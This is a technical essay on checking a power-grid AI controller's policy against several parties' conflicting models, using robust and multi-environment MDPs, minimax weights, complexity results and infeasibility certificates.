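Suppose the operator and the regulator are planning a job with two stages, and a failure at either stage counts as harm. The operator expects trouble only at stage 1 and the regulator only at stage 2.

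| | Failure at stage 1 | Failure at stage 2 | Failure at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's model | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Regulator's model | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst case in the rectangular set | 10% | 10% | 19% |

Robust value iteration starts with stage 2, where the worst failure probability is the regulator's 10%. At stage 1 the worst figure is the operator's 10%, and the job reaches stage 2 with the remaining 90%. The total is

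10% + 90% × 10% = 19%.

With a limit of 12%, both parties would approve the job, but a check against the robust MDP would reject it. The gap widens with more parties. If ten parties each expect a 10% chance of failure at a different stage, the rectangular set allows a total failure probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, while every party still puts the total at 10%.

This is also how the rectangular hull in the previous section raised the coin flip's worst case from 0.9% to 1.6%. A rectangular set would likewise raise the worst case for a policy that alternates P and Q weekly.

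Testing a policy against a rectangular set errs only on the side of caution. The set contains every party's own model, so a policy that passes in every model in the set passes for every party. Developers can therefore use a robust MDP as a quick first test, although the caution may reduce performance a lot. If no policy passes, they still don't know whether a single policy could satisfy all the parties.

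Researchers have also studied sets that are only partly rectangular. Grand-Clément covers a class called "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many transition probabilities can depart from their normal values. If both stages normally have no failures and at most one stage's failure rate can rise to 10%, the job's worst-case failure rate is 10%, which is what each party believes.

### Keeping each model whole

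A *multi-environment MDP* avoids the invented combinations. It has one set of states, one set of actions and a finite list of transition functions, one per environment. One environment is true from start to finish, but the controller isn't told which. For the unanimity rule, each party's model is one environment. Raskin and Sankur, who introduced the framework in 2014, give the example of a treatment guideline that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors can't tell apart in advance. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) mentions a use closer to the power grid, in which several experts each give their own account of how a system behaves.

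Because the environment stays the same, the controller can learn about it. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) illustrates this with a card game. The deck has three cards. In environment 1, two are of type 1 and one is of type 2, and in environment 2 the counts are reversed. On each turn, the player can either draw a card, look at it and put it back, or guess which type is more common. The player wins by guessing correctly.

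A player who has to guess after one draw should name the type drawn, which is right with probability 2/3 in both environments. With three draws, naming the type that came up more often is right with probability 20/27, or 74%, and with 25 draws the probability is about 96%. More draws can bring the player as close to certainty as she likes, but she can never be certain, because an unlucky sample is always possible.

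A player who starts with a belief about the deck can update it by Bayes' rule. If she gives environment 2 a probability of 3/4, drawing a card of type 2 raises that probability to 6/7, and drawing a card of type 1 lowers it to 3/5.

Modeling the same game as a robust MDP gives very different results. In the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains both environments, the worst case can depend on the player's guess, so every guess is wrong and her guaranteed chance of winning is 0. In an s-rectangular set, the deck can't depend on her guess, so she can guess at random and win with probability 1/2. In both cases the draws are useless, since the deck that produced them need not be the deck that determines whether her guess is right. Raskin and Sankur make this point about models that allow a fresh choice at every step. They call such models "overly pessimistic" because the models ignore what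 the controller has observed.

On the power grid, blackouts are too rare to teach the AI system much. But the two models might also disagree about common events, such as small faults in the cable. Suppose the system alternates between P and Q for the first tenth of the year while it counts faults. It then picks the policy that suits the likelier model, and in either model it picks correctly with probability 90%. If the risk is even across the year, both parties put the total at

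0.1 × 0.9% + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1.6%) = 0.4%,

rounded to one decimal place. This is less than half the 0.9% risk of the coin flip. The original example has no such evidence, so there the coin flip remains the best that the system can do with P, Q and N.

### Memory and randomisation

A policy that learns has to remember what it has seen. Randour and colleagues give the example of a commuter who doesn't know whether there is a train strike, a highway accident, both or neither. He wants at least a 95% chance of reaching work within 40 minutes if there is no strike, 50 minutes if there is only a strike, and 75 minutes if there are both a strike and an accident.

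One policy meets all of these targets. Under it, he walks to the station and waits for a train at most twice. If none comes, he runs home and takes the car, and he leaves the highway for a longer road only after failing twice to move forward. He arrives in time with a probability of at least 99% if there is no strike, about 97% if there is only a strike, and 99% if there are both. He doesn't need to know in advance which environment he is in, because he can learn enough from his failed attempts to choose what to do next. The example also shows that each environment can have its own limit, as the own-model version of the unanimity rule allows.

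Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that policies that reach a target with probability 1 in every environment can need memory exponential in the number of environments. If some observations are impossible in some environments, a policy may have to remember which environments it has ruled out. With ten environments, there are 1,023 possible sets of remaining environments.

Sometimes no policy with finite memory is optimal. In one of Raskin and Sankur's examples, the controller observes a random process that stops at an unpredictable time, and then has to guess the environment. The best policy compares how likely the entire history is in each environment, which requires a tally with no upper bound. But finite-memory policies can come as close as desired to any achievable probabilities, so a developer with a little room below the limit can restrict the search to policies that a verifier can check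 exactly.

Randomisation helps for the same reason as in the coin flip between P and Q. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four actions and two environments. Action a is best in one environment and action b in the other, and choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Choosing between actions c and d with equal probability guarantees 0.75, even though neither is the best action in either environment. A developer who only mixes the parties' favourite policies can therefore miss the best compromise.

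Brice and colleagues also prove that, for a task with a fixed number of steps and n environments, the developer never has to mix more than n deterministic policies. Each deterministic policy corresponds to a point with n coordinates, one for its result in each environment, and mixing policies averages their points. Carathéodory's theorem shows that n + 1 points are enough to produce any such average. One fewer is enough here because the new policy only has to do at least as well as the old one in each environment. Two parties therefore need a mix of at most two policies, and three parties need at most three, which is how many the maxmin choice for the grid used (P, Q and N).

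### The least favourable weights

Averages over the models are easier to optimise than worst cases, and Bordais and Raskin prove an exact connection between the two. Let S(π, mᵢ) be the probability that policy π succeeds in party i's model, for example by avoiding a major blackout. Give each model a weight wᵢ of at least zero, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

max over π of min over i of S(π, mᵢ) = min over w of max over π of Σ wᵢ S(π, mᵢ).

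The left-hand side is the best worst-case value. The right-hand side is the lowest value, over all choices of weights, of the best average a policy can achieve under those weights. (Strictly, the maximum over policies should be a supremum, because the policies may only approach the best value, as in the card game.) The theorem covers a broad class of goals, including reaching a target and avoiding harm.

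Half of the theorem is easy to see. A policy that succeeds with probability at least 99% in every model also averages at least 99% under any weights, so the right-hand side can't be lower than the left. The other half follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, applied to a game in which a developer picks a policy at random and an opponent picks an environment. Bordais and Raskin then show that the developer can replace a random choice among whole policies with a single policy that randomises as it goes.

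The two-party grid confirms the result. The table lists the policy with the best average at each of several weights on the operator's model, with the remaining weight on the regulator's.

| Weight on the operator's model | Best policy | Average probability of no major blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Q | 99.8% |
| 20% | Q | 99.52% |
| 50% | P, Q or any mixture of them | 99.1% |
| 80% | P | 99.52% |
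| 100% | P | 99.8% |

The lowest figure is 99.1%, at equal weights. The coin flip has a risk of 0.9% in both models, so its worst-case value is also 99.1%, and the two sides of the equation are equal.

The case with the residents' association works the same way. Weights of 20% for the operator, 20% for the regulator and 60% for the residents give P, Q and N the same average risk of 1.02%. Every mixture of the three therefore has that average risk too, so no mixture can have a worst case below that. This confirms that the mixture of 30% P, 30% Q and 40% N is the maxmin choice. A developer can prove that a policy is the best available just by publishing the right weights.

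The weights show only which models are hardest to satisfy together, not what anybody believes. The operator hasn't concluded that its model has only a 50% chance of being right, and nobody has judged the residents' engineers to be three times as reliable as the others.

Not every policy that does best under these weights is a good choice. With two parties and equal weights, P has the same average as the coin flip, but its risk in the regulator's model is 1.6%. A developer who solves the averaged problem and deploys whatever policy the software returns may therefore break the limit. The theorem gives the right value, but the developer still has to find a mixture that achieves it in every model and then run the n checks.

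A policy is guaranteed to pass in every model if its average risk is low enough, as a step in one of Bordais and Raskin's proofs shows. If the smallest weight is d and the average risk is at most d × t, then the risk is at most t in every model. With two equally weighted models and a limit of 1%, an average risk of up to 0.5% is enough. The coin flip's average is 0.9%, so this test is inconclusive and the verifier has to check each model separately.

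To find the best average for given weights, Bordais and Raskin treat the weights as the controller's starting belief and update it by Bayes' rule after each informative step. They show that after enough of these steps, the belief in at least one environment is very likely to be close to zero. Dropping that environment changes the answer only slightly, so the algorithm drops it and repeats the process until only an ordinary MDP is left.

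Searching for the least favourable weights is manageable because moving one percentage point of weight from one model to another changes the best average by at most one percentage point. With two models, the algorithm repeatedly narrows the range of possible weights, and halving the error takes only a few more rounds. With more models, it tries a fine grid of weights, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of models.

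### How hard the search is

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems by how fast the required time or memory grows with the size of the input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomially growing memory, although it may need exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. The main results for multi-environment MDPs are:

| Task | Difficulty | Source |
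|---|---|---|
| Succeed with probability 1 in two environments | Polynomial time | Raskin and Sankur |
| Reach a target with probability 1 in any number of environments | PSPACE-complete | van der Vegt and colleagues |
| Meet a given probability limit in two environments | NP-hard | Raskin and Sankur |
| Approximate the best worst-case probability in any number of environments | Exponential memory, or polynomial memory if the models' probabilities are coarse | Bordais and Raskin |
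| Find the best worst-case reward over a fixed number of steps when the controller sees only part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Brice and colleagues |

Success with probability 1 is the easier kind of goal because small differences between probabilities often don't matter. Bordais and Raskin report that Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024) and Chatterjee, Doyen, Raskin and Sankur (2025) extended the PSPACE result to broader classes of long-run goals.

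Meeting a 1% limit on blackouts is one of the harder problems. Raskin and Sankur prove that meeting such limits is NP-hard even for two environments in which the system never returns to a state after leaving it. The proof holds whether or not the policy may use memory. If the developer fixes the amount of memory the policy may use in advance, the problem becomes a system of quadratic equations, which a computer can solve in polynomial space.

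An approximate answer is often good enough. In the *gap problem*, the algorithm must answer yes if some policy reaches the required probability and no if every policy misses it by at least a margin ε. In between, it may give either answer. The 2025 paper solved this problem using doubly exponential memory, and Bordais and Raskin's theorem lowered this to exponential. A developer can allow for the margin by aiming for a stricter limit, such as a 0.9% risk when the parties allow 1%.

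These results are discouraging, but the problem is easier than its closest relative, the *partially observable MDP*, in which the controller never sees the full state. Many questions about partially observable MDPs with unlimited running times are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in all cases. In a multi-environment MDP, the controller can't see which environment is true, but it sees everything else. The true environment never changes, so once the controller has ruled out an environment, it never has to reconsider it.

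Real controllers often can't see the full state either, since a sensor may be broken or a battery's condition unknown. Brice and colleagues show that adding several environments to a partially observable problem with a fixed number of steps leaves it in the same complexity class, PSPACE. A year of hourly decisions has 8,760 steps, so in theory their result applies to the grid. But solving the problem can take exponential time, which is practical only for small models.

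### What current tools can solve

The most impressive published results are for an easier task, finding several policies that together cover all the models. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for huge families of similar MDPs. For one family of 94 million MDPs, in less than half an hour, the tool found 246 policies that together cover every member. Solving the MDPs one by one covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours.

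However, the tool can choose different policies for different MDPs. This suits a delivery robot that scans a room for obstacles before it plans a route. For the power grid, it would add nothing to P and Q, since each party's model already has a policy that passes in it.

Still, the tool does look for single policies that work for many models. It sets up a game in which one player chooses each action and an opponent then chooses which MDP determines its outcome. If the first player can guarantee the required probability, her policy works in every MDP in the family. If she can't, the result is inconclusive, and the tool splits the family in two and tries again. The game has the same weakness as a rectangular set because the opponent can switch models mid-run.

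One test exposes this weakness. A robot has to deliver coffee to four desks in an empty room without knowing where the desks are. A single policy, visiting every spot in the room, works for all of the roughly 7,000 arrangements. The tool can't find this policy because the opponent in the game keeps moving the desks out of the robot's way. It ends up with 2,238 policies instead.

In other tests the game does much better. For a family of about 4,000 drone models with about 20,000 states, the tool took 36 seconds to find one policy that works in every model that has a working policy. But the models in such a family are variations on one design, and may be far more alike than the models of parties who disagree about what causes blackouts.

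Tools that search directly for one policy that can use memory have handled smaller problems. In their review of this work, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite one method that supports up to 10 MDPs or 300 states and another tested on tens of MDPs. A newer prototype by van der Vegt and colleagues, built on Storm, outperforms methods designed for general partially observable MDPs, but it handles only targets that the policy must reach with probability 1. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Brice and colleagues report that their algorithm is significantly faster than the only earlier exact one.

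Under the unanimity rule, the size of the models is probably a bigger obstacle than their number, since an approval process might involve five or ten parties but probably not thousands. Even a crude model of a power grid, with ten levels of demand, five levels of battery charge and three lines that either work or don't, has 10 × 5 × 2³ = 400 states, and a realistic model would have far more. Developers will therefore have to simplify the parties' models or search with heuristics that may miss good policies. If the verifier uses a simplified version of a party's model, that party has to accept it.

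## How much performance the worst case costs

A rule that judges every policy by its worst case can reject a safe policy, or rank a policy above one that would achieve more. Critics who call such a rule over-conservative may mean either problem.

A rule is over-conservative *relative to the parties* if it rejects more policies or gives up more benefit than any party's own model would justify. For example, both parties put the risk of the coin flip between P and Q at 0.9%, while the rectangular hull gives 1.6%, so a verifier that used the hull would reject a policy that both parties consider safe enough. A rule is over-conservative *relative to the truth* if it requires more caution than the true model does. If the operator is right, P's risk is only 0.2%, so rejecting P is over-conservative relative to the truth, but not relative to the parties, because the regulator's model puts that risk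 at 1.6%.

If the verifier computes the unanimity rule exactly, it rejects only policies that fail in at least one party's model. Any other rejection comes from a shortcut in the calculation, and the developer can find it by checking the policy in each party's model. Nobody can identify in advance which rejections are wrong under the true model, since that would require knowing the true model. A rejection caused by a shortcut can still be correct. For example, if the true risk of the coin flip were 1.3%, for a reason that neither party had thought of, a verifier that used the hull would be right to reject it, even though it passes in both parties' models.

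### Where the excess comes from

Under the unanimity rule, a policy passes or fails on its *binding model*, the party's model in which it does worst, and that model may be very inaccurate. Suppose nine parties correctly put a policy's risk at 0.3%, and a tenth puts it at 1.1%. The policy fails, and would still fail if ninety more parties with accurate models joined. The harm from this mistake depends on what happens instead. If the operator is right and the parties keep manual operation because the regulator rejects P, the yearly risk is 1.2% instead of 0.2%, or about one extra major blackout a century.

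Rectangular sets add combinations of beliefs that nobody holds. In the two-stage job, for example, they include a 19% risk, though both parties put the risk at 10%. Mannor, Mebel and Xu argue in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) that treating the uncertainty at each state separately means assuming that everything goes as badly as possible at once, which rarely happens. The sets that make the best use of limited data are also often not rectangular, according to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023).

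A third source is that the parties may count caution more than once. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that, where feasible, conservatively overstate the effects relevant to the safety specification. This makes sense for a single model, because it puts errors on the safe side. Under the unanimity rule, however, the margins accumulate:

- Each party adds a margin to its own model. If a blackout requires five things to go wrong in succession and the party raises each of the five probabilities by half, it overstates the risk by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.
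- The verifier may be able to prove only an upper bound on the risk in that model.
- The rule then takes the highest figure across the parties.
- The limit itself may already include a margin.

Suppose both parties' best estimate for the coin flip is 0.9%, and each raises it by a quarter to be safe. The coin flip then fails at about 1.1%, although neither party believes it exceeds the limit. To avoid this, the parties could report their best estimates and margins separately, and agree to apply the margin in only one place, such as the limit.

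### More parties, fewer approvals

Suppose 90% of the policies a developer might submit pass in each party's model, and the results are independent across models. A policy then has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing in all the models if there are ten parties, and a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) if there are twenty, even though no party has become stricter.

Real models are rarely independent. Engineers read the same studies, use the same software and train at the same universities. If ten parties rely on only three independent models between them, the probability of approval is 0.9³, or 73%. For a smoother case, suppose that all the models give the same verdict with probability c, and otherwise judge independently. The probability that n models all pass the policy is then

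c × 0.9 + (1 − c) × 0.9ⁿ.

| Probability c of a common verdict | Ten models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 51% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

Opposed models have the reverse effect. If a tenth of the policies fail in each of ten models, and no policy fails in more than one, then no policy passes in all ten. The operator and the regulator are opposed in this way about P and Q, since each rejects the policy the other prefers.

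A low approval rate doesn't by itself mean that verification is too conservative, because some of the rejected policies may be dangerous. Suppose each model has an even chance of revealing that a policy is unsafe. Ten independent models would then all miss the danger only once in 1,024 times. Correlation between the models also weakens this protection. If all ten share a blind spot, they are no better than one model at finding the dangers it hides.

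Honest errors alone can make the rule reject safe policies. Suppose a policy's true risk is 0.7%, and each party's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Each party then has a 93% chance of approving the policy, but the chance that all of them approve it is 50% with ten parties and 25% with twenty. This happens because the rule depends on the highest estimate, which with ten parties exceeds the true risk by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, or 0.3 percentage points.

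### Measured losses and gains

The performance a robust solution gives up is usually called the *price of robustness*, after the title of a 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim. They also introduced the *budget of uncertainty*, which limits how far the numbers in a model may be from their estimates, both individually and in total. To measure the price of robustness, researchers need a *nominal model*, their best single estimate of how the system behaves. They then compare the policy that does best in the nominal model with the policy that has the best worst case.

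*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) reports such comparisons for two small problems. The first is maintaining a machine that has eight stages of wear and two kinds of repair. The second is choosing among three drug doses for a patient with five health states and a sixth for death. A living patient earns 10 points per period on the low dose, 8 on the medium and 6 on the high, so the doctor has to balance survival against invasive treatment.

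The experimenters let each transition probability differ from its estimate by at most 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09, and tried two kinds of uncertainty set. The *s-rectangular set* allows separate errors at each state. The *factor set* builds all transitions from a few shared patterns and allows errors only in those patterns, on the assumption that common causes, such as a patient's genetics, affect many transitions together.

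In the following table, the best nominal policy scores 100 in the nominal model. Each cell gives the points the robust policy lost in the nominal model, followed by the points it gained in the worst case of its own set.

| Problem and set | Errors up to 0.05 | Errors up to 0.07 | Errors up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, s-rectangular | 0.72 lost, 0.16 gained | 1.47 lost, 0.53 gained | 2.19 lost, 1.16 gained |
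| Machine, factor | none | none | none |
| Patient, s-rectangular | 8.52 lost, 6.34 gained | 8.65 lost, 7.02 gained | 10.44 lost, 7.18 gained |
| Patient, factor | none | 7.08 lost, 0.55 gained | 7.08 lost, 0.93 gained |

Whenever the robust policy differed from the nominal one in these scores, it lost more points in the nominal model than it gained in the worst case, though the tradeoff looks better in percentage terms. With errors up to 0.09 in the s-rectangular set, the nominal policy for the patient falls from 100 to 31.51 in the worst case. The robust policy raises this to 38.69, a 23% gain, but scores about 10% lower in the nominal model. For the machine, the nominal policy still scores 85.46 in the worst case, so a robust policy can improve it much less.

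The experimenters also tested the policies on 10,000 random models around the estimate, since the actual errors may not be the worst possible ones. For the machine, with errors up to 0.09, the nominal policy averaged 97.6 and the s-rectangular robust policy averaged 95.8. For the patient, with errors up to 0.05, the factor policy scored the same as the nominal policy, averaging 82.1, while the s-rectangular policy averaged 74.5. The s-rectangular policies' protection against the worst errors therefore reduced their average performance under random ones.

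Published models of cardiovascular risk conflict, so medical researchers face a problem close to the parties' own. In *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) look for one policy that does well across several such models. In their case study, on preventive treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol, they maximise a weighted average over the models, so a good result in one model can make up for a bad result in another. ISE Magazine (2021) reports that the approach lowered expected regret, the average shortfall from the best policy for each model. This supports planning for several models at once, but it doesn't measure how much performance a worst-case rule gives up. A companion paper, *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle et al., 2021), reports that the value of solving such problems can depend heavily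 on how much the models differ.

Unlike all these experiments, the parties' problem has no common nominal model, so each party measures the loss in performance in its own model. Accepting the coin flip instead of P lowers safety by 0.7 percentage points in the operator's model and raises it by the same amount in the regulator's.

### When the price is worth paying

Defenders of worst-case rules say that accepting a known loss protects against an unknown error. The doctor can calculate in advance that the robust treatment policy gives up 10.44 points if the estimates are right, but has no way to calculate how wrong they are.

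The measurements support this defence only if bad models are likely enough. Let L be the robust policy's loss in the nominal model and G its gain in worst-case performance. Suppose the only alternative to the nominal model is the one in which the nominal policy does worst. The robust policy then has the better average if the probability of that bad model exceeds L / (L + G). (The true threshold may be lower, because the robust policy may gain more than G in that model.) With errors up to 0.09 and s-rectangular sets, the threshold is about 59% for the patient and 65% for the machine. For the patient with the factor set, it is 88%. For the coin flip, with the operator's model as the nominal one, it is 50%.

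These probabilities are high for a model that the analyst chose because it was the worst in the set. A decision-maker who cares only about average points would rarely accept this loss. Accepting it makes more sense for someone who thinks errors will tend to fall where they do the most damage, for example because an adversary will look for them.

A safety limit changes the calculation because a policy either meets it or fails. If the doctor had to guarantee at least 35 points in every model of the s-rectangular set with errors up to 0.09, the nominal policy would fail with 31.51 and the robust policy would pass with 38.69, so the 7.18-point difference would matter a lot. If the minimum were 45, both policies would fail, and the robust policy's loss in the nominal model would bring no benefit. The case for accepting such a loss is therefore strongest when a policy narrowly misses the limit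 in its worst model and a modest loss in other models would bring it within the limit.

The sacrifice is also easier to defend if it is something other than safety. A grid operator who spends more on fuel to keep a reserve turbine warm gives up money for fewer blackouts, and can compare the two. But under the coin flip, each party accepts more risk in its own model to reduce the risk in a model it thinks is wrong. Each party is then trading one risk of blackouts for another, and the defence depends on how much it doubts its own model.

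### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

A *coupled uncertainty set*, in which an error at one state leaves less room for errors at others, can reduce the performance loss without dropping unanimity. Mannor and colleagues' "lightning does not strike twice" sets, for example, let the nominal model be wrong at no more than D states. With D = 0, the planner trusts the nominal model completely, and with D equal to the number of states, the model can be wrong at every state at once, as in a rectangular set.

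In the ten-stage job from the previous section, every party puts the total failure probability at 10%, but the worst case over the rectangular set is about 65%. If the nominal model has no failures, the worst case is 10% with D = 1, 19% with D = 2, and about 27% with D = 3.

Agreement remains unanimous as long as the set contains every party's model. Here D = 1 is enough, because each model differs from the nominal one at only one stage. If an eleventh party expected trouble at three stages, D would have to be 3. The parties must also agree on a nominal model as a reference point, though none of them has to believe it.

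To justify a small D, the 2012 paper proves a bound for errors that occur independently. If state s is wrong with probability αₛ and A is the sum of these probabilities, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of wrong states is at most

A + ⅓ ln(1/δ) × (1 + √(1 + 18A / ln(1/δ))).

For 100 states that are each wrong with probability 2%, A is 2. With δ = 1%, the bound is about 8.1, so a planner can set D to 8 instead of 100. (The exact binomial calculation gives 6.) But the bound assumes the errors are independent, and the operator fears that a cold spell will make many batteries fail together, which can use up any small budget in one night.

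The difficulty of planning depends on when the errors are fixed. In the *non-adaptive* version, nature chooses the wrong states at the start and the controller never learns which they are. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even if the possible errors at each state lie on a line between two models. The problem becomes easy when only the rewards are uncertain. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* argues that an earlier hardness proof doesn't apply to sets with one small overall limit on the size of the errors, because that proof needs a very wide set. The version that limits the number of wrong states is still NP-hard.

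In the *adaptive* version, nature decides at each step whether to use up one of its errors, and the controller finds out afterwards. The planner adds the number of remaining errors, d, to the state and works backwards from the end. For the probability of harm, the calculation is

V(s, d) = min over a of max { Σ p⁰(s′) V(s′, d), max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′, d − 1) },

where p⁰ is the nominal distribution after action a in state s, and V on the right-hand side is the value one step later. The first term applies if nature leaves the model alone, and the second if it spends an error. When d is 0, only the first term remains. Since d can take only D + 1 values, the problem stays manageable.

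The inventors tried this on a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but twenty arrive at once on random rush days. The shop pays for unsold stock and for customers it can't serve. In 100,000 simulated runs for each of three rush probabilities, a budget close to the expected number of rushes did about as well as the best policy for someone who knew about the rushes. Ignoring rushes or preparing for one every day did worse. The test suited the method, since the rushes were independent and easy to see.

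The adaptive version works only if errors are visible, as Grand-Clément emphasises. The controller has to know how many errors have occurred, not just which states it has visited. Mannor and colleagues consider this realistic when an outside signal accompanies the error, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or when the error produces events that would otherwise be almost impossible. A rise in battery failures from 1% to 3% meets neither condition.

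In the adaptive version, the coin flip also doesn't reduce the worst-case risk. Suppose that in the nominal model both the cable and the batteries are sound, so P and Q each have a risk of 0.2%, and that one error can raise one of them to 1.6%. If nature chooses the error before the toss, the coin flip has a risk of 0.9%. If nature chooses after the toss, it can raise the risk of whichever policy the coin selected, so the risk is 1.6%. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising doesn't improve the best worst case in an sa-rectangular set, where nature reacts to each action, although randomising can help in an s-rectangular one.

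A generalisation called *k-rectangularity* covers coupled sets that don't involve counting. A set is k-rectangular if, whatever the controller has learned about the states it has visited, at most k different sets of possibilities remain for the other states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a budget of D errors has k = D + 1. Planning then needs at most k times as many states. However, Grand-Clément points out that a union of several rectangular sets can need a very large k, and that nobody has a clear way to extend the method to problems without a fixed end.

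A list of the parties' models is such a union, with one model in each part. Applying k-rectangularity to it would create a further problem, because the method assumes that the controller sees the true transition probabilities after each step. The controller would then learn which party was right as soon as it reached a state where their models differed. A real controller sees only what happened, so a policy could pass the calculation by relying on knowledge the controller won't have.

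Coupling doesn't always reduce pessimism either. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards don't depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst case over a factor set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. The rewards in the machine and patient problems meet this condition, so excluding combinations can't explain why the factor sets had milder worst cases in those experiments. A more likely reason is that the factor set for the patient allows smaller errors. If each probability can be off by at most τ, the errors after one action can add up to about 2.4τ in the factor set and 4.2τ in the s-rectangular set.

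### Paying for information

The AI system also loses less performance to uncertainty if it can learn which party's model is true. In the earlier example, where the system counts small cable faults for a tenth of the year before it chooses P or Q, the risk is about 0.4% in both models. A system that knew the true model from the start would have a risk of 0.2%, so uncertainty adds about 0.2 percentage points to the risk, compared with 0.7 under the coin flip.

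More evidence isn't always better. If the system spent half of the year counting faults and then chose correctly with probability 99%, its total risk would be

0.5 × 0.9% + 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 1.6%) = 0.56%,

rounded to two decimal places. It would choose better but have less time to benefit from the choice. Bordais and Raskin allow for a similar cost in their card game, where each request for another card can carry a fixed chance that the player has to guess immediately.

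The parties can easily agree on a system that learns, because each expects the evidence to favour its own model. The operator thinks the system will probably settle on P, and the regulator thinks it will probably settle on Q. But the 0.4% figure assumes that one of them is right about both small faults and major blackouts. If the operator understood blackouts better but the regulator predicted small faults better, the system would tend to choose Q, the more dangerous policy.

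## When no policy passes in every model

An AI system that learns can sometimes satisfy parties who disagree. If it can't learn enough, there may be no admissible policy, even among random mixtures of policies.

The residents' association has so far put the risk of a major blackout at 1.1% under P and Q, and the best mixture then came to 1.02% in all three models, just over the limit. Suppose its engineers find more faults in the AI controller and raise that estimate to 1.4%:

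| Policy | Operator's model | Regulator's model | Residents' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Q | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| N | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Let p, q and n be the probabilities with which a mixed policy selects P, Q and N. They add up to 1. In percentage points, the limits are

0.2p + 1.6q + 1.2n ≤ 1 (operator)

1.6p + 0.2q + 1.2n ≤ 1 (regulator)

1.4p + 1.4q + 0.9n ≤ 1 (residents).

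Adding the operator's and the regulator's inequalities gives 1.8(p + q) + 2.4n ≤ 2. Substituting p + q = 1 − n gives n ≤ 1/3. The residents' inequality becomes 1.4 − 0.5n ≤ 1, which requires n ≥ 0.8, so no mixture satisfies all three inequalities.

Switching the AI system off doesn't help, because N alone has a risk of 1.2% in two of the models, which is over the limit. The same is true if the parties approve nothing, because people then go on running the grid by hand.

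Robots can get stuck in the same way. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a self-driving car that must make way for an ambulance, never cross the double yellow line, and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. In a narrow or partly blocked lane, there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies all three rules. The controller then typically stops the car, which blocks the ambulance. The paper cites reports of robotaxis doing this in San Francisco and Austin.

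### Weights that prove the failure

A failed search doesn't prove that no passing policy exists, so the parties may suspect that the developer gave up too early. Bordais and Raskin's theorem on worst cases and averages offers a better explanation. If the best worst case misses the limit, then some weighting of the models makes every policy miss it on average.

Here the weights are 0.3125 for the operator, 0.3125 for the regulator and 0.375 for the residents. The average risk of P is

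0.3125 × 0.2% + 0.3125 × 1.6% + 0.375 × 1.4% = 1.0875%.

Q has the same average, with the operator's and regulator's figures swapped. For N it is

0.625 × 1.2% + 0.375 × 0.9% = 1.0875%.

Every mixture of the three therefore averages 1.0875% too. A policy within the limit in all three models would average at most 1%, so no such policy exists. Anyone can check this with simple arithmetic, without trusting the developer or believing any of the models.

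Other weights also work. Equal weights give P and Q about 1.07% and N 1.1%. If the operator and the regulator have equal weights, any weight between 20% and 67% for the residents works. The weights above give the largest gap, so 1.0875% is also the lowest common limit that any mixture could meet.

The weights also give a lower bound on how much one party would have to raise its risk limit if the others kept theirs. This bound is the gap of 0.0875 points divided by the party's weight. The residents would have to accept at least 0.0875 / 0.375 = 0.23 points more risk, and the operator or the regulator at least 0.28 points. Any one of these increases is enough in this example, but in general it may not be, because the least favourable weights can change as a limit rises.

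These weights also give the developer a target, since a new policy can help only if its average risk under them is at most 1%. Meeting the target isn't always enough. Suppose a version of AI control with an extra reserve turbine has a risk of 0.8% in the operator's and regulator's models and 1.2% in the residents'. Its average is 0.95%, but no mixture that includes it passes either, because every such mixture averages above 1% when the residents' model has a weight of 60%.

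All of this assumes that the parties limit the same harm. If East limits floods in East and West limits floods in West, the developer can still prove that no policy meets both limits by showing that a weighted total of the parties' overruns, φᵢ(π, mᵢ) − tᵢ, is positive for every policy. But the total adds floods in one town to floods in another, so it isn't anybody's average risk. If one party limits the probability of a blackout and another limits the time without power, the weights also depend on whether the second party measures that time in hours or minutes.

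Computer scientists already use such proofs when a system has several goals. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz consider questions such as whether a policy can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error to at most 0.2. The software that answers these questions has had bugs, so they want each answer to come with a certificate. Their method uses Farkas' lemma, which implies that a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or can be combined, with non-negative weights, into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that returns such a certificate, including weights on the goals, whenever no policy meets all the bounds.

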